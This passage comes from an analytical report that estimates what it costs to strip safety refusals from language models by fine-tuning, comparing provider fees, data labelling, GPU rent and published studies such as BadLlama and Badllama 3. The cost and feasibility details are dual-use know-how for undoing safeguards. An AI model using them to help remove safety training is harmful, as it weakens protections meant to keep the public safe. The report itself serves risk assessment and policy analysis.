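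The calculation leaves out the instructions, which the model has to process with every item. If they take 500 tokens, the total rises to about 2 cents. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* allows 10,000 tokens per example, enough for long instructions and some reasoning. At 5 cents per million tokens, all 539 items would still cost only 27 cents.

Using a more expensive model can eliminate the saving. The same paper puts the cost of labelling with GPT-5.2 Pro at about 36 cents per example, at prices of $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens. Sorting 539 answers would then cost $194, more than four times Scale AI's price. Hakimi and colleagues labelled 25,974 comments with the ordinary GPT-5.2 for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. At that rate, sorting 539 answers would cost 58 cents.

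*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* objects to treating such prices as the true cost of the work, partly because running models on a university's own machines would have cost more than the researchers spent. This objection matters when comparing the resources that people and machines use, but a buyer pays only the list price. Gundlach and colleagues expect the list price of open-weight models to stay close to the cost of the hardware, because any company can host them and compete.

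### How good the labels are

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, a 2026 benchmark of harmful election posts, cites the often-repeated result that ChatGPT labelled text more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers at a thirtieth of the cost. The benchmark still combines labels from several models because the quality of any single model's output varies.

More recent comparisons suggest that models have trouble with the same texts as people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, models agreed with people more when the people agreed more with each other. Crowdworkers agreed with those people less often than the models did. An automatic label is therefore also likely to be unreliable when two readers disagree about a text, and it is not obvious whose answer should count as correct. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), however, reports that people still do better than models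 with sarcasm, ambiguity and subtle context.

The study by Hakimi and colleagues is the most useful here because it compares people and models on offensive material under the same instructions. Agreement among the human readers was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.43 and 0.49 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance). An independent expert agreed with the majority of readers on 88% of a sample, and on 96% of the comments on which the readers were unanimous.

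The models' results depended on how the researchers asked the question. GPT-5.2 flagged 21.8% of the comments, almost exactly the share in the human test set, when it was asked first whether a comment referred to immigrants and then whether it was hostile. It flagged 30.2% when it was asked a single overall question. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, flagged 30.6% even with the two-part question. A large mismatch with the test set's share shows that something is wrong, but a close match doesn't prove that a model flagged the right comments.

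Sorting answers to harmful requests is probably easier in one respect, because a flat refusal is simple to recognize. Distinguishing an answer that complies from one that complies with a warning is closer to the judgements on which people disagree.

Checking the software's work also takes human time. Hakimi and colleagues needed 1,200 comments with several human labels each to measure how well the models did. Judging by hours worked, roughly $250 of the $416 they spent on people went to that test set. That is about nine times what it cost to have GPT-5.2 label the entire pool. A less careful user could check far fewer comments. Checking a hundred at a minute each takes an hour and 40 minutes, worth $28 at $17 an hour.

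*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites savings of 50% to 96% when a model labels everything and people review only the items it is least confident about. It also cites evidence that reviewers who see the model's label tend to go along with it, feel more confident and work no faster. Some of what looks like human checking is therefore only agreement with the model.

### What wrong labels do to a dataset

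A sorter can discard a usable answer or keep an unusable one, and the two mistakes have different costs. Two rates describe them. Recall is the share of usable answers that the sorter keeps, and precision is the share of kept answers that are usable. With *N* answers, of which a share *q* are usable:

answers kept = *N* × *q* × recall / precision

Suppose 340 of the 539 answers are usable, and a classifier keeps 95% of those and 20% of the rest. The resulting dataset has 323 good pairs and 40 bad ones, a precision of 89%, and the buyer has lost 17 usable pairs. At the 2023 price of about 50 cents a pair, those 17 cost less than $9.

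The 40 bad pairs cost nothing extra to produce but make the dataset worse, because training on answers that did not do what the prompt asked would push the model toward the behavior the attacker wants to remove. It is unclear how many bad pairs would noticeably weaken the effect of fine-tuning, because Zhan and colleagues did not vary the quality of their labels.

According to *Double Triangle Annotation*, language models tend toward high recall and low precision, so they keep too much. Rewriting the instructions after human feedback only partly corrects this. Automatic sorting is therefore likely to save money but produce a less clean dataset, although the size of that trade-off will vary by model.

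Scattered labeling errors partly cancel out in a large dataset, but a consistent bias remains however many examples the buyer adds. Most of the model setups that Hakimi and colleagues tried flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition, and a classifier trained on those setups' labels would learn to do the same. Even so, a classifier trained on 24,774 of GPT-5.2's labels outperformed one trained on 3,800 human labels, so for that task at least, quantity made up for any shortcomings in the cheaper labels.

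### The price of a usable pair

Each usable pair cost 53 cents, which is the full $180 divided by the 340 answers kept after sorting (63% of 539). The earlier figure of 49 cents is lower because it excludes the cost of writing the 59 test prompts.

| | 2023 estimate | Free prompts, human labels | Free prompts, automatic labels | The same, with 100 answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | $135 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
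| Generating answers | $2 | $2 | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Sorting answers | $43 | $43 | $0.02 | $28 |
| Cost per usable pair | $0.53 | $0.13 | $0.0003 | $0.08 |

The first two columns use 2023 prices and the last two use 2026 prices, with instructions of 500 tokens per item. An hour and 40 minutes of checking raises the price of an automatically sorted pair from a small fraction of a cent to 8 cents, not far below the 13 cents for paid labels. Most of the remaining cost is the attacker's own time, which is not included in price lists and which a careless attacker can save by skipping the checking.

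Because automation is cheap, the share of usable answers also has almost no effect on the total cost. In 2023, writing, answering and sorting one prompt cost 31 cents, so if only one answer in ten had been usable, each usable pair would have cost $3.10. With free prompts and automatic sorting, it would cost a fifth of a cent. An hour of work at the assistants' $17 wage costs as much as generating and sorting about 80,000 answers automatically.

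## Fine-tuning fees across model generations

With public prompts and automatic sorting, the dataset for the 2023 fine-tuning job costs about 11 cents. The provider's fine-tuning fee is then nearly the whole cost, compared with about a quarter in Zhan and colleagues' estimate. Since 2023, providers have changed their fees and the models they offer, and in 2026 OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service.

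### How providers set the fee

Billing by the token makes small jobs cheap because the fee shrinks in proportion to the dataset, which an hourly fee does not. When Microsoft switched to per-token prices in June 2024, it compared the two methods on two GPT-3.5 jobs. The first trained on 45,000 tokens for three epochs and took an hour and a half, which cost $67.50 by the hour and would have cost $1.08 by the token. The second trained on 2.2 million tokens for one epoch and took an hour and a quarter, which cost $85 by the hour and would have cost about $18 by the token.

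The second job processed 16 times as many tokens in less time. The two jobs used different versions of GPT-3.5, so the comparison is rough, but the smaller job probably spent most of its time on overhead such as loading the model. In May 2024, Microsoft charged $102 an hour to train GPT-4. If the 2023 job had taken an hour and a half on Microsoft's service, it would have cost $153, more than twice the $63 that Zhan and colleagues assumed. Their estimate was probably too low only under hourly billing.

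OpenAI still bills reinforcement fine-tuning by time. An hour on o4-mini costs $100, as much as four million tokens of ordinary training on GPT-4.1, or about 15 runs of the 2023 job. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, however, lists the same per-token price for reinforcement and ordinary fine-tuning, $10 per million tokens on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that the method can't help a model that never succeeds at the task, because there is nothing to reinforce. In a job like the 2023 study's, the training file supplies the answers, so the relevant price is that of ordinary fine-tuning.

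OpenAI has at times offered free training. From August 20 to September 23, 2024, it gave every organization a million free training tokens a day on GPT-4o and two million on the smaller GPT-4o mini. The 2023 job uses 263,229 tokens, so a customer could have run it three times a day on GPT-4o without paying a training fee.

### The cost of using the result

OpenAI charges more for output from a fine-tuned model than from the ordinary version, but the premium has shrunk. When fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo opened in August 2023, OpenAI charged $16 per million output tokens for fine-tuned versions, eight times the ordinary price. By April 2024, it had cut the output price to $6 and the input price from $12 to $3. Premiums remained large for two older models on the same price list. Fine-tuned davinci-002 cost six times as much to run as the original, and fine-tuned babbage-002 cost four times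 as much.

Most fine-tuned Gemini models cost the same to run as the originals. Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the usual price for three of them, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, if the customer runs the model in a particular region instead of on the global service.

These rates hardly matter to someone who sends a few hundred requests. OpenAI charges $12 per million output tokens for fine-tuned GPT-4.1, so a thousand exchanges as long as the average training pair would cost at most $3.10. The same exchanges would have cost up to $23 on fine-tuned GPT-4.

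Hosting a fine-tuned model can cost much more than training it. In May 2024, Microsoft charged $5 an hour, or $120 a day, to keep a fine-tuned GPT-4 deployed. After 13 hours, the customer would have paid more for hosting than Zhan and colleagues assumed for training. In *Save Big on Hosting Your Fine-Tuned Models on Azure OpenAI Service*, published two months later, Microsoft employee AliciaFrame (2024) announced lower hosting charges for many models because customers had found experimenting too expensive.

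### The 2023 job at later prices

The job in the 2023 estimate has 263,229 billable tokens. It is small and well defined, so it is a convenient unit for comparing price lists.

The table below includes prices from OpenAI, Google and Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines that trains open-weight models on the company's hardware. Google's prices come from its current list and from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* from June 2025. Tinker's prices come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, which lists them by model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker opened to general customers in December 2025.

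The estimated price of about $4 for GPT-4o mini is inferred from The Decoder's *OpenAI slashes fine-tuning costs for GPT-4o mini with special limited-time offer*, which reports that fine-tuning this model cost half as much as fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Model | Source and date of price | Per million training tokens | The 2023 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI, August 2023 | $8 | $2.11 |
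| GPT-4, assumed price | Zhan and colleagues, 2023 | $240 | $63.17 |
| GPT-4, listed price | OpenAI, August 2024 | $90 | $23.69 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | OpenAI, August 2024 | $45 | $11.85 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | OpenAI, August 2024 | $25 | $6.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | The Decoder, 2024 | about $4 | about $1 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI, November 2026 | $25 | $6.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI, November 2026 | $5 | $1.32 |
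| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google Cloud, June 2025 | $80 | $21.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google Cloud, June 2025 | $8 | $2.11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google Cloud, June 2025 | $3 | $0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google Cloud, November 2026 | $25 | $6.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Cloud, November 2026 | $5 | $1.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud, November 2026 | $10 | $2.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Google Cloud, November 2026 | $6.72 | $1.77 |
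| gpt-oss-20b | Thinking Machines, November 2026 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Thinking Machines, November 2026 | $4.84 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Thinking Machines, November 2026 | $32 | $8.42 |

The last column shows what the job would cost but doesn't indicate whether it would work. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and another model might need more data, more epochs or several attempts. The token count would also vary somewhat between model families, because each divides text into tokens differently.

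Google's current price list almost certainly uses the wrong unit for training Gemini 2.0 Flash. It gives the price as $0.003 in a table of prices per million tokens, but the June 2025 list gives $3 per million, which equals $0.003 per thousand. At $0.003 per million, the job would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

At November 2026 prices, removing the safeguards costs less than $9 on every model in the table and less than $3 on most of them. Fees have not fallen steadily. OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens for GPT-4o in August 2024 and still charged the same for GPT-4.1 more than two years later. Google's fee for its mid-priced Flash models fell from $8 to $3, then rose to $5 and $10. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines raised its prices in July 2026, when the fee for the small model Qwen3-8B went from 40 to 44 cents per million tokens.

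The fee for fine-tuning a model of a given ability may still have fallen, since Gemini 3.8 Flash is much newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash. But nobody seems to have built an index of fine-tuning fees that adjusts for capability, as there is for inference prices, and price lists alone can't provide that adjustment.

Huynh estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as the underlying machine time for small models. At 44 cents per million tokens, the 2023 job costs 12 cents on Qwen3-8B, so the machine time would be worth 3 to 6 cents. Renting an A100 from DeepInfra for a full hour would cost $1.49, which is more than Tinker's fee even with the markup, so the minimum rental matters more than the hourly rate for a job this small.

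### Why the fee did not rise thirtyfold

OpenAI's later training price for GPT-4 was about 11 times GPT-3.5's, well below the factor of 30 that Zhan and colleagues used. Their factor would hold only if training prices rose in proportion to generation prices.

Google's prices don't follow the rule either, and no single multiplier would have predicted its training fees. Training Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 10 times as much as training Gemini 1.5 Flash, while its output cost almost 17 times as much. Training Gemini 2.5 Pro cost five times as much as training Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its output cost only four times as much. The training price of Gemini 1.5 Flash was about 27 times its output price, assuming about four characters per token. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the two prices are nearly equal, at $10 for training and $9 for output.

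Applying the factor of 30 to later models would have been a worse mistake, because OpenAI's newer models cost customers less to train than GPT-4 did. By August 2024, OpenAI was advising customers to choose GPT-4o over GPT-4, saying it was twice as fast and three times cheaper to train. At listed prices, it was 3.6 times cheaper to train. OpenAI also said that GPT-4o was more than 10 times cheaper to run, which is true of input tokens (12 times) but not of output tokens (six times). The training fee roughly tripled from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 to GPT-4.1 in 2026.

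The most likely explanation is that the cost of training depends on how much calculation the model does for each token, and a stronger model need not do 30 times as much. Thinking Machines publishes its models' sizes alongside their prices, so this can be checked. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many parameters but use only some of them for any one token. Thinking Machines prices these models by the parameters in use. Qwen3.8-27B uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token and costs $4.10 per million tokens to train. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, 37 times as many, but uses 32 billion at a time and costs only 18% more.

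Fees track model size only loosely. Thinking Machines charges $6.60 for a Qwen model that uses 17 billion parameters at a time, which is more than it charges for Kimi K2.6. Google Cloud charges $8.46 for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and $6.57 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Demand, hardware and marketing presumably explain these differences. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their own models, so it is only an inference that the same thing happened between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

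The price also depends on the length of the training texts. Thinking Machines charges $4.84 per million tokens to train Kimi K2.6 on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and $15.40 per million on texts of up to 128,000. The pairs in the 2023 study averaged 258 tokens, so the lower price would apply.

### The whole bill recomputed

The new total depends far more on how the attacker gets the data than on which model they train. The first column below uses the $180 dataset from 2023, which included paid writing and human labels. The second uses public prompts and automatic sorting, which cost 11 cents. The third adds an hour and 40 minutes of checking at $17 an hour.

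| Model | Dataset as in 2023 | Public prompts, automatic sorting | The same, with 100 answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $186.58 | $6.69 | $35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $181.32 | $1.43 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $182.63 | $2.74 | $31 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $188.42 | $8.53 | $37 |

With the 2023 dataset, replacing the assumed GPT-4 fee with GPT-4.1's cuts the total cost by 23%, from $243 to about $187. The fee is then only $7, less than 4% of the total, so an attacker who pays people to write and label the data would gain little from further cuts in fees.

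An attacker who automates that work pays $6.69, about a thirty-sixth of the original estimate. Roughly three quarters of the reduction comes from cheaper data and one quarter from the lower fine-tuning fee. The fee makes up 98% of the $6.69.

Lower fees have a larger effect on the cost of failed attempts. The $63 that Zhan and colleagues assumed for one run on GPT-4 would pay for nine runs on GPT-4.1. If one attempt in four succeeds, the expected total, including failures, is about $26. Building a new dataset for each attempt would add only 33 cents, whereas three more datasets would have cost $540 in 2023.

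A smaller dataset cuts the fee further. Fine-tuning on Zhan and colleagues' smallest dataset, about 34 pairs, still removed nearly all of GPT-4's refusals. Three epochs on that much data would cost 66 cents on GPT-4.1. Below about a dollar, the fee is no longer a useful measure of what the attack costs, because the attacker's own time costs more.

### What customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, so a newcomer could not buy the $6.58 GPT-4.1 job that November. On July 2, OpenAI also excluded organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

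Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI shuts down their base models. It will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will therefore be able to use the result for about eight days, unless they arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI says may be possible for some developers.

The choice of models had already narrowed. In a May 2026 forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer complained that customers could use only versions of GPT-4.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. By November, OpenAI's fine-tuning price list included only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both of which predate GPT-5.

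In 2023, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, to customers who have to replace GPT-4.1. The fine-tuning fee is about a tenth of the assumed GPT-4 price, but it pays for a model well behind the company's best.

OpenAI attributed the closure to improvements in its ordinary models. In an email quoted by Tessl, a software company, OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats" than earlier ones. Customers would therefore have less need to fine-tune for these tasks. OpenAI gives no reason in its published timetable for closing the service. Its general introduction to the retirement schedule mentions launching "safer and more capable models", but that refers to replacing old models, not to ending fine-tuning. It is unknown whether fine-tuning attacks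 played any part in the decision.

Microsoft sells access to many of the same models and is keeping them longer. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), written by a Microsoft employee in February, said that from April Microsoft would be the only company still offering fine-tuning for those two models. Customers who signed up by March 31 could continue training until at least the end of September 2026 and use the resulting models until March 2027.

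By June 2026, Microsoft had pushed both dates back about six months. Under the newer schedule, existing customers can fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run the fine-tuned models until October 2027. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 could therefore remain in use on Microsoft's service for nine months after OpenAI shuts down its own. Other customers can fine-tune only until Microsoft retires the original models, which the schedule set for October 2026.

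Google still lets customers fine-tune fairly recent models, though not its newest generation, and its price list has no notice that the service is closing. In November 2026, Google Cloud listed fine-tuning prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It listed none for any Gemini 4 model, although it priced several of them for ordinary use.

Open-weight models offer the widest choice. Thinking Machines lists more than 20, from gpt-oss-20b to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Like OpenAI, it also withdraws models, and it retired six versions of Llama on June 12, 2026. Withdrawing an open-weight model has less effect, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can train them elsewhere. Google still offers training for Llama 3.3 70B and three smaller Llama models that Thinking Machines dropped.

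## What other studies paid, and what their figures count

Other research groups have put the cost of removing a model's refusals at from under 20 cents to almost $500. Most of them counted only one expense, either the provider's fee or the rent of a processor, so their totals can't be compared directly with each other or with the GPT-4 study's $245.

### Fees for closed models

The best-known low figure came out a month before the GPT-4 study. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for which OpenAI charged less than $0.20. (The lead author, Xiangyu Qi, also led the 2024 study of shallow safety alignment.)

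The researchers tested the model on 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the success rate counts only answers that scored 5. This standard is stricter than the one in the GPT-4 study, which also counted answers that complied but included a warning. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Using more examples made little difference, with a rate of 87.0% for 50 examples and 91.8% for 100.

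OpenAI charged $8 per million training tokens, so 20 cents would have bought 25,000 tokens. The researchers trained on ten examples for five epochs, and every epoch was billed, so each example could have been up to 500 tokens long. If the examples were as long as the average pair in the GPT-4 study (258 tokens), the job cost about 10 cents.

The figure covers only the fee. The researchers took their examples from a published dataset, read them to confirm they were harmful, and had GPT-4 score 330 answers for each model they tested. An attacker could skip the scoring but would still need the data.

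Qi and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on each of two popular collections of harmless instructions, Alpaca and Dolly. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. For Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate rose from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly.

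Customers who accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose pay only for the job they wanted, and they may not notice the change. That fee can be far higher than an attacker's. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o mini cost $17.42 on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly. The price of a fine-tuning job is therefore a poor indicator of how much it weakened a model's refusals.

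Fees were still low in 2026. For *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues paid $1.70 each to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 30 cents for GPT-4.1 mini and 10 cents for GPT-4.1 nano. Success rates ranged from 55% to 82%.

### Machine time for open-weight models

Studies of open-weight models usually report GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for an hour) instead of a fee. Multiplying the GPU-hours by an hourly rental price gives the cost in dollars.

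In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals of Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200, which is less than 133 GPU-hours at $1.50 per hour. They used a computing cluster belonging to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so the $200 is what the time would have cost to rent. *unrlhf efficiently undoing llm safeguards*, a post from Conjecture, the company where Gade worked, puts the cost of similar work at about $160.

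The model refused 99% of 520 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 2% afterwards. Software counted these refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Because this method is crude, the researchers also wrote a second test of 783 requests and hired three contractors to judge the answers. The fine-tuned model complied with about 99.5% of the requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech. It scored slightly worse than the original on most of eight standard tests. The $200 does not cover the contractors or the training data.

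Gade and colleagues compare their cost with that of Meta's original training of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which would have been about $553,000 at the same hourly rate, or at least 2,700 times as much. Meta also hired more than 350 people for one stage of the safety training.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 and used a single GPU to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned model refused about 1% of requests on two tests and kept its scores on two tests of general ability.

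By 2024 the machine time had fallen to minutes. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on one A100 in five minutes for the 8-billion-parameter version and 45 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter version. Newer methods cut these times to one minute and 30 minutes. At $1.50 an hour, almost exactly DeepInfra's price in November 2026, the slower runs cost 13 cents and $1.13, and the faster ones 2.5 cents and 75 cents. Volkov gives upper limits of 50 cents and $2.50 for the slower runs, which are high enough to cover more expensive hosts.

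Volkov also describes a longer trend in the computation needed to remove safeguards from models of roughly equal ability, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from actual attacks. The 2022 figure is much less reliable, because it is scaled up from a 2023 project that taught a small model to follow instructions and did not involve removing refusals.

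Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Buncher*, used between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours to alter models of three to eight billion parameters. They list five earlier studies that used between 0.38 and 1.08. They also cite three projects that used 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours to turn a base model into an assistant, which is called instruction-tuning from scratch. An attacker could do the same and leave out the refusal training, but the researchers estimate that this would take 270 to 1,400 times as much compute as their attacks.

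Those ratios come from dividing 500 and 2,560 by 1.83, and they mix different processors. The 2,560 hours were on A100s, while the attacks ran on H200s, which are newer and more expensive. If an H200 rents for twice as much as an A100, the upper ratio falls to about 700. The comparison also leaves out the cheaper option of using a model without refusals that someone else has already published. Gade and colleagues tested a free one based on Llama 2 13B. It refused only 13% of the 520 requests, but its answers were less helpful than those of their own model.

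The highest figure is from an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* describes as an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that researchers from Brown University and several other institutions used less than $500 of computing. The work took about ten hours, and refusals reportedly fell from 100% to 5%.

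As of 2026, defences built into open weights are not reliable. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that no known method definitively prevents further training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav raised success rates against two such defences from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

The table converts GPU-hours to dollars at $1.50 each, or at an assumed $3 for the H200s that Feng and colleagues used. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

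| Study | Model | Amount | What it counts | What it leaves out | Success rate | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | under $0.20 | Fee | Data, labour | 89% | – |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | under $245 | Data, labelling, assumed fee | Failed runs, testing | 95% | Up to 3 points |
| Gade and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 13B | under $200 | GPU rent | Data, labour | 98% | Slight on most tests |
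| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | under $200 | GPU rent | Data, labour | about 99% | Little or none |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3 8B | $0.03 to $0.13 | GPU rent | Data, labour | 86% to 98% | Up to 8 points |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3 70B | $0.75 to $1.13 | GPU rent | Data, labour | 77% to 100% | Up to 8 points |
| Feng and colleagues, 2026 | 3 to 8 billion parameters | $3.00 to $5.49 | GPU rent | Data, labour | – | – |
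| Nexairi, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | under $500 | Computing | About ten hours of work | about 95% | – |
| Yoon and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4.1 | $1.70 | Fee | Data, labour | 70% | Less than in earlier attacks |

The success rates are not strictly comparable. Volkov counted 11 ways of measuring success in the literature, which vary in their test requests and in who or what judges the answers. His own ranges cover six categories of request and three methods. They exclude requests for copyrighted text, on which all known methods do badly.

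### From 20 cents to $245

The two best-known figures, from Qi and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues, differ by a factor of more than 1,000 but do not conflict. The lower one is a fee for a tiny job on a cheap model, and the higher one is a whole bill for a larger job on an expensive model. At 258 tokens per example, the ten-example job comes to $0.1032. The GPT-4 job had 20.4 times as many billable tokens, at an assumed price 30 times as high, and its dataset cost $180:

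$0.1032 × 20.4 × 30 + $180 ≈ $243

At the GPT-4 study's price of 53 cents per pair, the ten pairs used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 would have cost $5.30. Adding the fine-tuning fee the GPT-3.5 study is famous for, at most 20 cents, brings the total to at most $5.50. The fee is less than 4% of that total.

### The same accounts for every study

To compare the other studies, we add a price for data to each. Volkov reports that, in the two 2023 Llama studies, Gade and colleagues used about 18,000 pairs and Lermen and colleagues used about 5,000 better ones. He reused both datasets, so he paid nothing extra for data. In the table, we price each pair first at 53 cents, the 2023 cost, and then at 0.03 cents, the cost with free prompts and automatic sorting.

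| Study and model | Training | Pairs | Total, 2023 data prices | Total, automated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.20 | 10 | $5.50 | $0.20 |
| Zhan and colleagues, GPT-4 | $63 | 340 | $243 | $63 |
| Gade and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat 13B | $200 | 18,000 | $9,740 | $205 |
| Lermen and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat 70B | $200 | 5,000 | $2,850 | $202 |
| Volkov, Llama 3 70B, 30 minutes | $0.75 | 5,000 | $2,651 | $2.25 |

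At 2023 data prices, the open-weight runs that looked cheap become the most expensive in the table, and training accounts for little of their totals. But 10 to 340 pairs were enough for the two OpenAI models, so the 18,000 pairs probably reflect how easily the researchers could produce data rather than how much the task required. If the data is generated automatically, the totals are again close to the cost of training alone.

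Labour is harder to add because most of the studies do not report hours. The Kimi K2.5 evaluation does, and its ten hours would cost $170 at the $17 hourly wage of the GPT-4 study's assistants. But someone who can fine-tune a trillion-parameter model could charge several times as much. At $100 an hour, the work would cost $1,000, at least twice as much as the computing.

The $500 limit for Kimi K2.5 also seems high for a single run. Thinking Machines would charge $1.27 to run the 2023 job on Kimi K2.6, a closely related model, so $500 would pay for about 390 runs. The researchers may have trained on far more data, tried many versions or rented a whole cluster of processors. If they tried many versions, their figure is one of the few published that include some of the cost of finding a method that works.

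*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, states that removing protections is far cheaper when a model's weights are public, but the cost figures in the studies it cites do not show this. Training alone cost at most $200 in the 2023 Llama studies, $63 in the GPT-4 study and 20 cents in the GPT-3.5 study. The later figures are close together, at 75 cents to $1.13 for Llama 3 70B and $1.70 for GPT-4.1. Open weights may still be cheaper overall, because an attacker does not have to get past a provider's checks, but none of these studies estimates that saving.

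### Cost per capable model

Volkov warns that a model can have a high success rate and produce gibberish, because the measure registers an attempt to answer and not the quality of the answer. A better measure is the cost of a model that complies and still works:

cost per capable model = cost of one attempt / share of attempts that produce a capable model

This formula requires a definition of "capable", which could be a model that answers at least 80% of harmful test requests and loses no more than three points on any test of ability. If an attempt costs $1 and meets both conditions one time in five, the cost per capable model is $5. An attempt that costs $3 but meets them nine times in ten brings that down to $3.33.

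The altered GPT-4 meets this standard, with a success rate of 95% and a largest loss of 3.0 points. Llama 3 8B does not, because all three methods Volkov tried lowered its score on school-level math, from 76% to between 68% and 71%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, two methods lowered the math score by 5 and 8 points, and the third raised it by about a point. By this definition, the model altered at the lowest cost in the comparison, 2.5 cents, does not count as capable.

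That verdict depends on the limit chosen. With a limit of ten points, all of Volkov's models would pass. He describes the losses as minimal, and some of the drop may be noise because he used shortened tests that only estimate the full scores.

Exam-style tests also measure only indirectly what an attacker would care about. Gade and colleagues came closest to a direct measure by having a person rate each answer's helpfulness on a three-point scale. The altered Llama 2 refused almost nothing, but its answers averaged between "moderately" and "very" helpful. A 98% success rate therefore overstates how often it gave a fully useful answer.

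Nearly all of these studies omit the share of fine-tuning attempts that produce a capable model. The 88.8% success rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is a share of requests, not of fine-tuning jobs, so dividing 20 cents by 0.888 would not give the cost per capable model. Until researchers report their failed runs, the published amounts are only lower limits on that cost for the method and data they describe.

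Once somebody has paid to remove an open-weight model's safeguards and published the result, others can download it instead of paying to fine-tune their own. Volkov notes that a good version of Llama 3 70B without refusals was publicly available 20 days after the model's release.

### Model size and strength

Larger models cost more to alter, roughly in proportion to their size. With standard methods, Volkov needed nine times as long for a Llama 3 model with about nine times as many parameters. The newer methods saved proportionally more time on the smaller model, so with them the larger one took 30 times as long. Feng and colleagues needed 1.00 to 1.33 GPU-hours for a model with three billion parameters and 1.83 for one with eight billion. The 2023 figure of $200 for models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters doesn't show how cost changes with size, because it is only an upper limit for all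 three.

OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes, but its fees follow the same pattern. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 cost 17 times as much as fine-tuning GPT-4.1 nano, but the difference was only $1.60, too little to influence the choice of model.

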